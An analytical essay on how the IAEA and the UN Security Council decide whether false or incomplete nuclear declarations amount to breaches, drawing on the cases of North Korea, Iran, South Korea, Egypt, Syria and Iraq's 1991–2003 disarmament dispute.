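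North Korea had earlier invited the agency to visit any site, listed or not, but now refused access to these two. It argued that they were military sites and that the agency was relying on another country's intelligence. On 9 February 1993, the IAEA formally requested a special inspection, which its agreement with North Korea allowed when the country's information was inadequate. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the agency's reply that a site's military status did not exempt it if the agency had reason to think it relevant. The governing board saw the satellite pictures in a closed session and, on 25 February, called the access "essential and urgent". North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT.

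On 1 April 1993, the board found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed to cooperate and had denied access. The board also found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted to weapons, and it reported both findings to the Security Council. It did not formally find that the initial report was false, and Blix had told it that he did not want to assume this lightly. The refusal of access was easier to prove because North Korea had stated it in its own letters.

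Even so, there was very strong evidence that the report was false. The dates from the glove boxes contradicted the claim of a single campaign. Albright describes two scenarios that the inspectors developed to explain the results, and in both, North Korea had separated plutonium it had not declared.

The extra plutonium amounted to a few tens of grams at most if it came from North Korea's research reactor, but it might have been several kilograms if it came from the Yongbyon reactor. Using intelligence as well as the inspection results, Albright estimated that North Korea might have separated between 6 and 13 kilograms, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. He cautioned that such estimates may be high, because nobody wanted to underestimate what North Korea had.

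The best remaining evidence was in the reactor. North Korea said that nearly all the fuel had been there since the reactor started in 1986. If it had secretly replaced the first load, the newer rods would be less irradiated. The IAEA wanted to measure a few hundred rods from known positions, because irradiation varies across the core.

North Korea began unloading the fuel in May 1994 without the arrangements the IAEA had requested. It worked quickly, with a machine that Western intelligence services had not known about, and refused to let inspectors select rods. It offered them samples from the storage pond, where they could no longer tell which part of the reactor a rod came from. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported Blix's warning that the agency would soon be unable to verify how much plutonium had been produced. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it could no longer select the rods it needed.

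## Deciding whether a discrepancy is a breach: Iran and milder cases

The inspectors who found that North Korea's waste did not match its plutonium could not rule that North Korea had broken its agreement. Only the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, can do that. The governors depend on the agency's staff for the facts but vote on behalf of their governments. Member states have never agreed on what "non-compliance" means, so the board has to decide in each case how serious an omission must be to count.

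### Who decides

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's 1957 statute, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, who heads the agency and passes the report to the board. The board tells the state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred" and reports the matter to the Security Council. Read literally, the article would require the board to report every confirmed breach to the Council, even an entry that a clerk forgot to make.

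*Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay 2015) explains that officials settle most problems long before that. An inspector who finds a mismatch first asks the plant's operator about it. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the question moves up through the safeguards department to its head, who gives the Director General a list of open cases every month. Most of these cases have mundane causes, such as broken equipment. The Director General can still call in the country's ambassador or write to a minister before telling the board. This process lets an honest state correct a mistake without embarrassment, and it protects the agency if its own staff made the mistake.

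Officials use their judgment even where they have a numerical threshold. The agency's staff formally class a gap in a state's nuclear material as a discrepancy only if it exceeds 100 grams. The first gap in North Korea was 60 grams. According to Findlay, the inspector Olli Heinonen wanted to tell the Director General anyway, because he suspected that North Korea had more undeclared material and thought it had been evasive. His colleagues agreed after considerable debate.

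The safeguards agreements that states sign with the agency make the last steps of this process less strict, and they do not use the word "non-compliance". Article 19 of Iran's agreement, which covers material the agency cannot verify, allows the board to report to the Security Council but does not require it to. The board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Under Article III.B.4 of the statute, the agency also notifies the Council of questions that fall within the Council's responsibilities, whether or not anyone has proved a breach. Once the Council has a report, it can impose sanctions or do nothing.

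### Iran's unreported uranium, 2002 to 2006

In 2002 Iran faced allegations that it was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. The construction itself was not necessarily a breach under the old version of Code 3.1. Iran's handling of its uranium was easier to judge. In 2003 Iran acknowledged importing about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991 without reporting it. The amount was well below the limit for an exemption, but Iran had not asked for one.

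On 10 November 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the board of Iran's "breaches of its obligation to comply" with its agreement. According to Findlay's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (2016), he had reason to avoid the word "non-compliance". The United States wanted him to use it because, under the statute, doing so would send Iran's case to the Security Council, but France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and preferred to wait. The agency's lawyers advised ElBaradei that he could decide whether and when to use the word, and that it meant the same as "breach" or "failure to comply". The board copied his wording.

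If the terms mean the same thing, the board had grounds for a finding in November 2003. It made the finding on 24 September 2005, citing the breaches ElBaradei had reported two years earlier. By then Iran had resumed nuclear work it had agreed with the three European governments to suspend. The board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006.

The timing therefore depended more on the state of the negotiations than on the evidence. The delay had some benefit because Iran voluntarily gave inspectors the wider access of an additional protocol from December 2003 until February 2006, the month of the referral. Inspectors may have learned more in those two years than they would have after an early finding. But a government watching the case could conclude that a proven omission would have no formal consequence while talks were going well.

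### Four undeclared sites

The IAEA began a new investigation after allegations in September 2018 that Iran had stored nuclear material and equipment at a warehouse in Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. In 2019 it also asked Iran about Varamin, Marivan and Lavisan-Shian. The IAEA described its findings and Iran's responses in a May 2022 report.

At Turquzabad, satellite images showed workers scraping and landscaping the ground from November 2018. Inspectors took samples the following February and found particles of processed uranium. Some were natural uranium. Others were slightly enriched or slightly depleted, so they had come from a place with enrichment equipment or from equipment contaminated elsewhere. Their composition resembled that of particles that had previously reached Iran on imported centrifuge parts. The agency also concluded that trucks had taken some containers away intact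 in 2018. Iran replied that it could not identify where the containers or their contents were.

The agency traced some of these containers to Varamin. It assessed that Iran had run a small pilot plant there between 1999 and 2003 to process uranium ore and convert it into uranium oxide, and possibly into the compounds needed for enrichment. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004. It said the site had produced sodium sulphate, an ordinary industrial chemical. Neither the satellite images nor the samples supported this, and the explanation did not account for the uranium particles inspectors found in 2020.

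Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, had an outdoor area for testing explosives and a group of support buildings. The IAEA had information that Iran may have planned to use nuclear material there in 2003. Demolition of the support buildings began in July 2019, immediately after the agency told Iran about the Turquzabad samples. Iran refused access in January 2020 and granted it after an agreement that August. Samples from Marivan also contained processed uranium. Iran said that a foreign organisation had run a mine there until 1994 and that the area was then empty until 2018. Satellite images contradicted the claim that it was empty. The foreign government found nothing linking its organisation's work to the uranium.

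The agency could not get samples from Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, because Iran had cleared and levelled the site by 2004. The evidence concerned ten discs of uranium metal with a total weight of about ten kilograms. The agency assessed that in 2003 technicians there had drilled into at least one disc and chemically processed the flakes at least twice. It concluded that Iran had not declared the work or the material, although its agreement required it to.

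Of the four sites, Lavisan-Shian led the agency to its plainest conclusion that Iran had broken its duty to declare. Yet the agency also told Iran that it had no more questions about the site. It could not locate the drilled disc but accepted that Iran might have melted it down and mixed it into declared stock. The agency had identified this breach by March 2022, as the Institute for Science and International Security's *The IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2023) points out, but the board took another three years to make a formal finding.

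The questions about Marivan ended in a similar way. By May 2023 Iran had attributed the uranium to the old mine and its chemical laboratory, and the IAEA accepted this as "possible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. The agency still believed that Iran had conducted explosive experiments at Marivan in preparation for using neutron detectors. It kept its inquiries into Turquzabad and Varamin open because nobody had explained the particles or accounted for the material and equipment.

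A longer IAEA report, dated 31 May 2025, connected the sites. *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) summarises its main conclusions. The IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had kept material or equipment from it at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. At Lavisan-Shian, technicians had used the uranium to make neutron sources, small devices that can start the chain reaction in a bomb. At Marivan, they had carried out four tests of full-scale implosion systems, which use explosives to compress a bomb's core.

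The agency had therefore stopped asking about the two sites where the work most resembled bomb-making. Albright and his colleagues stress that "no longer outstanding" did not mean "resolved". The distinction makes sense for a verifier whose main job is to account for nuclear material, but a state can easily exploit it, because closing a question sounds like clearing the state of wrongdoing.

### Iran's defence

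Iran replied within days, in the *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It maintained that it had declared all its nuclear material and activities and that the agency had verified them. It added that the agency had never reported any diversion to weapons and had again concluded, for 2024, that Iran's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The 2024 conclusion covers only what Iran declared, so it does not show that Iran declared everything.

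Iran also argued that the case rested on forgeries supplied by Israel, which it called its arch-enemy. It dismissed photographs from Marivan as inauthentic and complained that the agency had used a single poor satellite image to connect the containers at Varamin with those at Turquzabad. A verifier should be wary of evidence from a government that wants a particular result. But the Marivan photographs matched commercial satellite images and what inspectors saw at the site. The agency itself collected the samples containing the uranium particles, which also supported the link between Varamin and Turquzabad.

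Iran suggested that saboteurs had planted the particles. It had offered no evidence for this in 2022, but by 2025 it said that its security services had found clues, which it had shown to the agency's head of safeguards on 28 May. Sabotage is conceivable, since a few particles would be easy to plant and Iran has enemies who would like to incriminate it. It would not explain why buildings came down and trucks removed containers, but Iran gave separate explanations for those. It said that a tenant at Turquzabad had altered the ground at the landlord's request before handing back the property, and that scrap-metal scavengers had knocked down an abandoned building at Marivan. Each explanation is possible, but the agency had to consider how likely it was that innocent work had disturbed one suspected site after another, in some cases soon after inspectors took an interest.

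Iran argued on legal grounds that the board had already closed the matter. In December 2015, after the nuclear deal with six world powers, the board had adopted a resolution that "closes the Board's consideration" of Iran's alleged weapons work. Findlay read the resolution more narrowly at the time, noting that the board had not declared all the issues resolved and had asked the Director General to report any new cause for concern. The particles from Turquzabad were certainly new, because inspectors collected them in 2019. Iran's argument is stronger against the agency's renewed account of Lavisan-Shian, much of which concerned work that the 2015 inquiry was supposed to settle.

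Iran had a fairer complaint about procedure. The Permanent Mission of Iran listed several claims that it had first seen in the May report, including the neutron sources and a match between particles from Turquzabad and those from a declared laboratory. The board voted twelve days after the report appeared, which left Iran little time to answer these claims. However, the agency had first asked about Varamin in August 2019, and Iran did not answer until March 2022.

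### What the board found in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance. The resolution's preamble gives the background, and its numbered paragraphs contain the decisions. The failure to declare appears in the preamble, where the board noted the Director General's conclusion that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad.

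In paragraph 3, the board instead based the finding itself on Iran's many failures since 2019 to provide the IAEA with "full and timely cooperation regarding undeclared nuclear material and activities". On this wording, Iran's breach was its conduct during the investigation. The omissions that led to the investigation explain why Iran had to cooperate, but the board did not formally rule that they were non-compliance.

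In paragraph 4 the board found, under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, that the agency could not verify that no material had been diverted to weapons. In paragraph 5 it added that the Director General's inability to confirm that the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council. The board did not find in either paragraph that Iran was building a weapon, though Iran still had to account for the material. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* emphasises that the May report found "no credible indications" of a current undeclared programme. The association also considered the evidence of past undeclared work clear and compelling.

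The board did not explain why it based its finding on Iran's lack of cooperation, but this was easier to defend than a finding about the omissions. Iran's delays and refusals were recent, and the agency's correspondence recorded them. To make a finding about the omissions, the governors would have had to endorse a reconstruction of events more than twenty years old and deal with Iran's argument about 2015. The board had made a similar choice in 1993, when it relied on North Korea's refusal of access and left open whether the country's initial report was false.

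Some governments and analysts would have preferred a more direct finding. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2024) argues that a state violates its agreement if its declaration is incomplete. The reasoning is sound, but for Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan the agency had concluded in 2022 only that it "cannot confirm" that Iran's declarations were correct and complete. A verifier can be unable to confirm a declaration that is true. For Lavisan-Shian, however, the agency had concluded that Iran had failed to declare the work. The board could have based a finding on that site alone, without deciding what the work was for.

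The choice affects what Iran must do to return to compliance. A state that has wrongly omitted something has to declare it, while one that has failed to cooperate has to start cooperating, which it may be able to do without admitting that its declaration was false. The board tried to prevent this by requiring Iran to take whatever steps the agency needed to vouch for the "correctness and completeness" of its declarations.

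The board also put off the report to the Security Council that the statute appears to make automatic, deciding to settle its "timing and content" later. According to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*, diplomats said that a referral would need a second resolution, much as the 2005 finding had preceded the 2006 referral. In November 2025 the board asked for reports covering Security Council resolutions as well as Iran's safeguards agreement. The Director General sent the June 2026 report, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), to the board and the Council in parallel.

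### South Korea, Egypt and Syria

Like Iran, South Korea and Egypt had failed to declare some of their nuclear work. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced only about a fifth of a gram, but some of it was enriched to 77%, far closer to weapons grade than the traces from Turquzabad. The inquiry then uncovered other unreported work, including the separation of a tiny quantity of plutonium in 1982. Egypt had failed to report some of its uranium and small experiments with it. The board received one written report on South Korea, in November 2004, and one on Egypt, in February 2005. It did not pursue either case further or make a formal finding of non-compliance.

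Syria received harsher treatment. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert. Syria cleared the debris, built over the site, and claimed that the building had been for missile production. The agency sought access and information for more than three years, with little success. In May 2011 it concluded that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" similar to North Korea's at Yongbyon, and that Syria should have declared it.

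The board agreed on 9 June 2011, finding Syria in non-compliance for building the reactor without declaring it and failing to supply design information. Findlay notes that the finding did not depend on missing nuclear material, a diversion to weapons or a refusal to cooperate. The omission was itself the breach, so the board did not have to decide what Syria meant to do with the plutonium.

The agency did have to decide what the building was, although it no longer existed. It relied on photographs from a member state, the structure's shape and size, its supply of cooling water from the Euphrates, and samples that pointed to nuclear activity. One of the agency's inspectors, Yousry Abushady, thought a reactor there was impossible. He did not work on the Syrian case, and the safeguards department heard his objections and overruled them.

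Some former officials thought the board had entered new territory by acting on a "best assessment" without firm proof. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of safeguards, thought the agency should have demanded a special inspection first, because a refusal would have strengthened the case. That approach would have made the finding against Syria more like the one against North Korea. But Syria could have avoided a refusal by admitting inspectors to a cleared site, where they might have found very little.

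Officials can disagree about whether even an open refusal counts as non-compliance. In February 2010, according to a leaked American cable that Findlay cites, the agency briefed governments on Syria's refusal of an inspection at a small declared reactor. The legal adviser said a flat refusal was inconsistent with Syria's obligations, but that talks about a new date were under way. Heinonen, by then head of safeguards, said privately that he would have called it non-compliance.

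The vote on Dair Alzour was 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions. Russia voted against, arguing that a destroyed reactor could not threaten international peace. That is a reason for the Security Council not to act, but it doesn't affect whether Syria broke its agreement, because ending a breach doesn't undo it. More than four years later, the Council had taken no action.

### The charge of selective judgment

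Iran's supporters have contrasted its treatment with that of states friendlier to the West. A post on the legal blog Arms Control Law, *2015 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2016), complained that the IAEA had singled Iran out for discriminatory standards. *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance* favors stricter enforcement but accepts part of the criticism. It says the IAEA was inconsistent in how it reported the cases of Iran, Libya, South Korea and Egypt, and that Iran has tried to exploit this. It considers the South Korean and Egyptian cases less worrying but still significant.

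The usual defence is that the cases differed in scale, concealment and cooperation. They did differ in scale, though how much depends on what one measures. Syria had built a reactor, and Iran had imported well over a tonne of uranium and later appeared to have hidden a pilot plant. South Korea's enriched uranium would have fitted on a fingertip, but its weight understates its importance, because the experiment showed that the country's scientists could enrich uranium to a high level by a method that is easy to hide.

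Concealment separates the cases more clearly. Iran and Syria cleared sites and gave explanations that conflicted with the physical evidence. South Korea had also kept its work secret, for 22 years in the case of plutonium, but it disclosed the laser experiments itself after accepting an additional protocol. It then helped inspectors investigate. If the board had punished South Korea as it punished Iran, other governments with old secrets would have had less reason to come forward.

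These differences justify different responses, but they do less to explain why the board found a breach in one case and made no finding in another. Cooperation after an omission cannot make the original declaration complete. The board also had a milder option. Findlay records that the board reported Romania and Libya to the Security Council "for information purposes only", signalling that it wanted no action. It could have found South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance, praised them for putting matters right and reported them in the same way. Iran would then have found it much harder to argue that the rule applied only to some states.

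Outsiders cannot easily check how far the inconsistency extends. The agency records lesser failures in an annual Safeguards Implementation Report, which it gives to member states but does not publish. Findlay wants the report published and complains that general assessments have hidden the troubling records of some states. Publication would embarrass governments over trivial lapses, and some might become less candid with inspectors. But unless the report is published, neither the agency nor its critics can show publicly whether the agency treats similar omissions alike.

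Politics also affects the result. Findlay found that support for non-compliance findings fell with each vote from Iraq in 1991 to Syria in 2011. He attributes this partly to the split between Western and non-aligned states and partly to more complicated cases and more ambiguous evidence. Nineteen members voted against Iran in 2025, slightly more than the 17 who voted against Syria but only just over half the board.

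### Whether intent should matter

Many governors on the IAEA's board want to know whether a state meant to build a bomb before they condemn it for an omission. Acton (2009), in *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, objects that the IAEA's investigators do not and cannot assess intentions. Most nuclear technology has both civilian and military uses, so nobody can settle a debate about motives by pointing to ambiguous activities. Acton thinks such debates make decisive action less likely and so weaken the non-proliferation system.

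Findlay sees more need for discretion. He considers it crucial to distinguish unintentional breaches from deliberate ones, and technical breaches from material ones. He doubts that any definition of non-compliance would end the disputes, because members would still argue about how it applied to doubtful cases. He also wants the agency's staff to supply the evidence and leave the board to declare non-compliance, so that the staff keep their reputation for neutrality.

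Acton has the stronger argument about the finding itself. Iran admitted the 1991 import, so the board could have called it a breach without knowing why Iran wanted the uranium. The two-year delay came from a dispute about consequences. Findlay's distinctions matter more after the finding, when the board must decide how to respond, because a government that forgot to declare a storeroom should not face the same penalty as one that bulldozed a laboratory.

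Even then, the board can often judge by conduct that inspectors can document. They can establish how much a state left out, who revealed the omission, whether anyone altered the site after the agency asked about it, and whether the state's explanations held up. This evidence helps to separate concealment from carelessness, which is usually all the board needs to know to choose a response, though it doesn't prove that the state wanted a weapon.

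A clearer threshold would not remove the need for political support. In *Deterring Safeguards Violations*, Acton (2009) identifies enforcement, especially the difficulty of building a consensus in the Security Council, as the main weakness of the non-proliferation system. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto action against a friendly state, even if the board's finding is well reasoned. A precise rule can still make it more awkward for governments to deny that a breach occurred.

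### The plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, and Iran declared another uranium enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the same day. The IAEA planned to inspect the plant on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning. The United States later joined the bombing, and the inspection never took place.

In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report to member states in which the agency also complained that Iran had not let it inspect the plant or see the design plans. Diplomats believed the plant was in a tunnel network that the bombing had targeted, but one senior diplomat said its location was unknown.

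The rest of Iran's declarations have also become harder to check. When the attacks began, Iran's foreign minister wrote that his country would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. The IAEA's Director General answered that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a safeguarded facility. On 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. By September the agency had received no accounting reports since the attacks began, and Iran had not discussed the older undeclared sites with it.

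Iran has some reason to fear that giving precise locations would help its enemies choose targets, and the agency offered to adapt its methods to Iran's security concerns. But the attacks had stopped inspections only temporarily. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the bombed sites.

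Because Iran declared the Isfahan plant, it cannot be accused of leaving the plant off its list, which would have been the simplest charge. But inspectors cannot check whether the declaration is correct until they know where the plant is and can go inside.

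## Judging what a false declaration proves: Iraq, 1991 to 2003

When a declaration turns out to be false, other governments usually suspect that the state is hiding whatever it promised not to have. That suspicion was right about Iraq in 1991, when it denied having weapons it still held. In 2003 Iraq's accounts of its weapons still had many gaps, but the suspicion was wrong. The United States led an invasion to remove weapons that Iraq had secretly destroyed almost twelve years earlier.

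### Four years of partial admissions

Iraq's duty to declare its weapons came from the ceasefire that followed its expulsion from Kuwait. Under Security Council Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, Iraq had fifteen days to list its chemical and biological weapons, its longer-range missiles and any material usable in nuclear weapons. Inspectors would then check the list and supervise the weapons' destruction. Economic sanctions would stay in place while Iraq disarmed.

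These inspectors had wider powers than the IAEA had in North Korea or Iran. In a lecture published by the University of Oxford (2023), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer explains that the arrangement treated Iraq as a defeated state, so inspectors could go anywhere and look at anything. Iraqi officials resisted, partly because they feared foreign intelligence services would use the inspections to spy on them.

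In its first declarations, in April 1991, Iraq listed some of its chemical weapons and missiles but denied having any biological weapons. It also left out its programme to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered that summer. On 15 August the Security Council adopted Resolution 707, which condemned Iraq's "serious violation of a number of its obligations" as a material breach and demanded full, final and complete disclosure. According to the Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the Legal Basis for Military Action*, part of Britain's official investigation of the war, this was the first resolution on Iraq to use the term "material breach". The Council based the finding on Iraq's broken promises to cooperate with inspectors as well as on its declarations.

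Over the following years Iraq submitted a series of disclosures, each supposedly full, final and complete. Until July 1995 it denied having made biological weapons. Inspectors then confronted it with records of imported growth medium, a nutrient for cultivating bacteria, in quantities that no Iraqi hospital could have used. Iraq admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. In August Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan, and Iraq soon admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

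The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for four years. They had destroyed many weapons, but they could not account for everything Iraq was thought to have made. Iraq said it had destroyed the rest itself. Other governments had good reason to doubt this because Iraq had lied about making weapons, but it could still have been telling the truth about destroying them.

### The declaration of December 2002

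On 8 November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which offered Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002) reprints the text. The Council decided that Iraq was still in material breach of the earlier resolutions and gave the inspectors stronger powers. It also required Iraq to submit, within 30 days, a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes and of any chemical, biological or nuclear work it said was civilian.

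Iraq delivered a declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December. Hans Blix, who then led the UN's inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, briefed the Council on 19 December. PBS NewsHour's *Chief Inspector Says Gaps Remain in Iraq Weapons Report* (2002) reports that he found much of the declaration repeated Iraq's earlier statements. It contained little new information about military work and did not resolve the questions left open in 1998. Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA said it might take some time to establish whether the declaration was true.

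On the same day, the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, called the gaps "material omissions" that amounted to another material breach. The White House's *Global Message* (2002), issued the next day, ruled out accidents, editing oversights and technical mistakes as the cause. It placed the burden of proof on Iraq: "We are convinced they do until they prove to us otherwise."

Blix and Powell described the same gaps but drew different conclusions from them. Blix said that without evidence the inspectors could not be confident that the old weapons were gone. That would have been true whether Iraq had hidden the weapons or had destroyed them without keeping proof. Powell treated the gaps as information Iraq had deliberately left out.

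Given Iraq's history, the Security Council was entitled to put the burden of proof on it. A state that must account for its old weapons and fails to is in breach, whatever the reason. But the burden of proof can only settle who is in breach, and does not make a missing document evidence that a weapon exists.

### Whether a false statement was enough

In paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441, the Council decided that "false statements or omissions" in Iraq's declarations "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply" with the resolution and cooperate fully "shall constitute a further material breach". The word "and" left it unclear whether a false declaration was a breach by itself or only if Iraq also obstructed the inspectors.

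Lawyers in the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the president authoritative legal advice, answered this question on the day Iraq delivered its declaration, before they had seen it. Their opinion, *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), signed by John Yoo, concludes that false statements or omissions "by themselves" would be a further material breach, because it reads "and" in the paragraph at issue as "or".

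Yoo showed that American courts have sometimes read "and" as "or" when a text's purpose required it. He then argued that the ordinary reading would lead to absurd results. If a breach required both a false declaration and a failure to cooperate, Iraq would not be in breach if it submitted an honest declaration and then turned the inspectors away, or even fought them. It also would not be in breach if it admitted to having weapons and refused to give them up, or if it cooperated fully with inspectors while disclosing nothing about its programmes.

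Only the last of these examples concerns a failure to declare without any obstruction, and even there the government discloses nothing, which is a much plainer failure than leaving some items out of 12,000 pages. The other examples show that obstruction must be a breach even when the declaration is honest, which nobody seriously disputed. Most of the diplomats' statements that Yoo quoted are limited in the same way, because they emphasise that Iraq had to disarm.

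The examples give the opinion some indirect support. If "and" can't require both failures, the simplest alternative is that either one is enough. But the Council might instead have meant that obstruction was always a material breach, while a false statement became one only if it was serious or part of a wider refusal to cooperate. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, took roughly this position in December 2002. He said the declaration had obvious omissions but that Iraq would be in material breach only if it impeded the inspectors.

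Yoo could have made a stronger argument without reading "and" as "or". Paragraph 3 of the resolution required an accurate, full and complete declaration, so a false one was itself a failure to comply and would satisfy both halves of paragraph 4. This argument's weakness is that it makes the words about false statements redundant, and lawyers usually assume that drafters included words for a reason. But reading "and" as "or" makes those words just as redundant.

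The opinion was therefore probably right that a false declaration could be a material breach without any obstruction. It was less convincing on how serious the falsehood had to be. Yoo declined to define "false statements or omissions", but noted that "any" of them would count according to a UN press release. He left out the end of that sentence in the release, which added that the breach "will be reported to the Council for assessment". The release also carries a notice that it is not an official record.

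Yoo's argument about purpose creates a further difficulty for a strict reading. He described honest declarations as "merely a means" of disarming Iraq, and if that is right, an omission that made no difference to disarmament would be hard to call material. Dorf (2003), in *Is Iraq in "Material Breach" of Its Obligations Under the U.N. Resolution?*, wrote that undeclared nuclear warheads under Saddam Hussein's mattress would obviously be a material breach and that typographical errors would not. Dorf thought the Security Council would have to judge the cases in between.

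Dorf compared the problem to a contract for computer keyboards. A delivery that is three days late is normally a minor breach, but the parties can agree beforehand that any delay over one day is material. In Paragraph 4, the Council similarly agreed beforehand that omissions would be a material breach, but it did not specify how large an omission had to be.

### "For assessment"

The opposing reading relied on paragraph 4's statement that a breach "will be reported to the Council for assessment", words that Yoo cut from the press release. Paragraph 12 provides for the Council to meet and consider the situation. On this reading, even if Iraq's declaration was false, the Security Council had to decide whether that was serious enough to matter.

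The drafting history supports this. Scott (2010), in *Postscript on "The Serious Consequences of Word Games"*, compared the successive drafts. The American and British draft of 21 October 2002 ended with the breach and did not provide for an assessment. A later draft provided for assessment under paragraphs "11 or 12", and the final one changed this to "11 and 12". Paragraph 11 concerns the inspectors' reports and paragraph 12 the Council's meeting. Press reports at the time credited the change with helping to win Russia's vote. The negotiators had thus argued over "or" and "and" in the same sentence in which Yoo, a month later, treated the two words as interchangeable.

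These words mattered because of an older authorisation to use force. In 1990 the Security Council had authorised states to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the region. The ceasefire suspended that authority but did not end it, and the United States and Britain argued that a material breach could revive it. The UN's legal counsel, Carl-August Fleischhauer, had accepted this theory in 1992 on two conditions. The Council, not individual governments, had to agree that Iraq had violated its obligations, and it had to consider the violation serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire.

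By February 2003, the US Office of Legal Counsel had advised that the president could decide whether Iraq was in material breach, and that Iraq's existing violations authorised the use of force. When Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, consulted American lawyers that month, they told him that any non-compliance was enough and that the inspectors were "reporters not assessors", according to the Iraq Inquiry. They acknowledged Britain's worry about trivial breaches, such as an hour's delay at a gate, but thought Iraq's violations were much more serious.

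Paragraph 4 doesn't specify who should report a breach. China and Russia said after the vote that only the inspectors could do so. British officials noted privately that the wording let the United States report one itself.

Britain had wanted a higher threshold from the start. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002* records that during the negotiations Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN, assured other Security Council members that a false declaration was not "on its own" a ground for war. In December the Foreign Office still held that deficiencies in the declaration could not justify war, though significant discrepancies could be a material breach if the inspectors later found them when checking it. Officials had also looked at seven earlier times the Council found Iraq in material breach. Each time, the Council seemed convinced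 that Iraq's conduct would seriously impede the inspectors.

Goldsmith's view changed during the winter. In a draft of 14 January 2003 he advised that force would need a further decision by the Council. If paragraph 4 had stopped at the word "obligations", he wrote, there would have been a good argument that the Council had authorised force in advance. But the words "for assessment" had to mean something, he reasoned, and if they required only a discussion, two governments could go to war even if most of the Council objected. He thought the best opposing argument was that France and Russia had tried and failed to make the need for a Council assessment explicit.

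On 7 March, after hearing the American and British negotiators' accounts, Goldsmith advised that there was a "reasonable case" for acting without another resolution, though a court might well disagree. By 13 March he considered this the "better view". The argument still required strong evidence that Iraq had failed to comply. His office asked the prime minister, Tony Blair, to confirm that he believed Iraq had committed further material breaches. Blair's private secretary did so the next day, in one sentence that largely repeated paragraph 4.

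The Iraq Inquiry did not rule on whether the war was legal, but it criticised how Britain had decided that Iraq was in breach. It found that senior ministers should have considered that question on the basis of formal advice. Its *Executive Summary* calls the reply from Blair's office "perfunctory" and concludes that the precise grounds for his decision remain unclear. The inquiry also traced the dispute to the negotiators, who wanted a unanimous vote and so left "deliberate ambiguities" about how serious a breach had to be, who would decide and whether the Council had to vote again.

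In the end both governments relied on Iraq's failure to cooperate as well as its false declaration. Blair's confirmation cited both, as did the second resolution that the United States and Britain drafted in early 2003, whose text CBS News published. On 17 March they abandoned the resolution without a vote because they could not win enough support. A clause that makes an omission a material breach can therefore leave the hardest decisions open, and governments will dispute them if the outcome may be war.

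### What the searchers found

The inspectors were back in Iraq from 27 November 2002 until 18 March 2003, the day before the invasion began. In that time they carried out more than 900 inspections at more than 500 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. They found no chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear weapons programme. Iraq generally let them into the places they asked to see but was much less helpful in answering questions about its past.

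The United States and its allies then set up the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. Its specialists could go anywhere, read captured files and question officials in custody. In 2004 the group reported that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, apart from a small number of old chemical munitions. It concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and found no credible sign that production had resumed. It also judged that Saddam Hussein had hoped to rebuild his programmes after sanctions ended.

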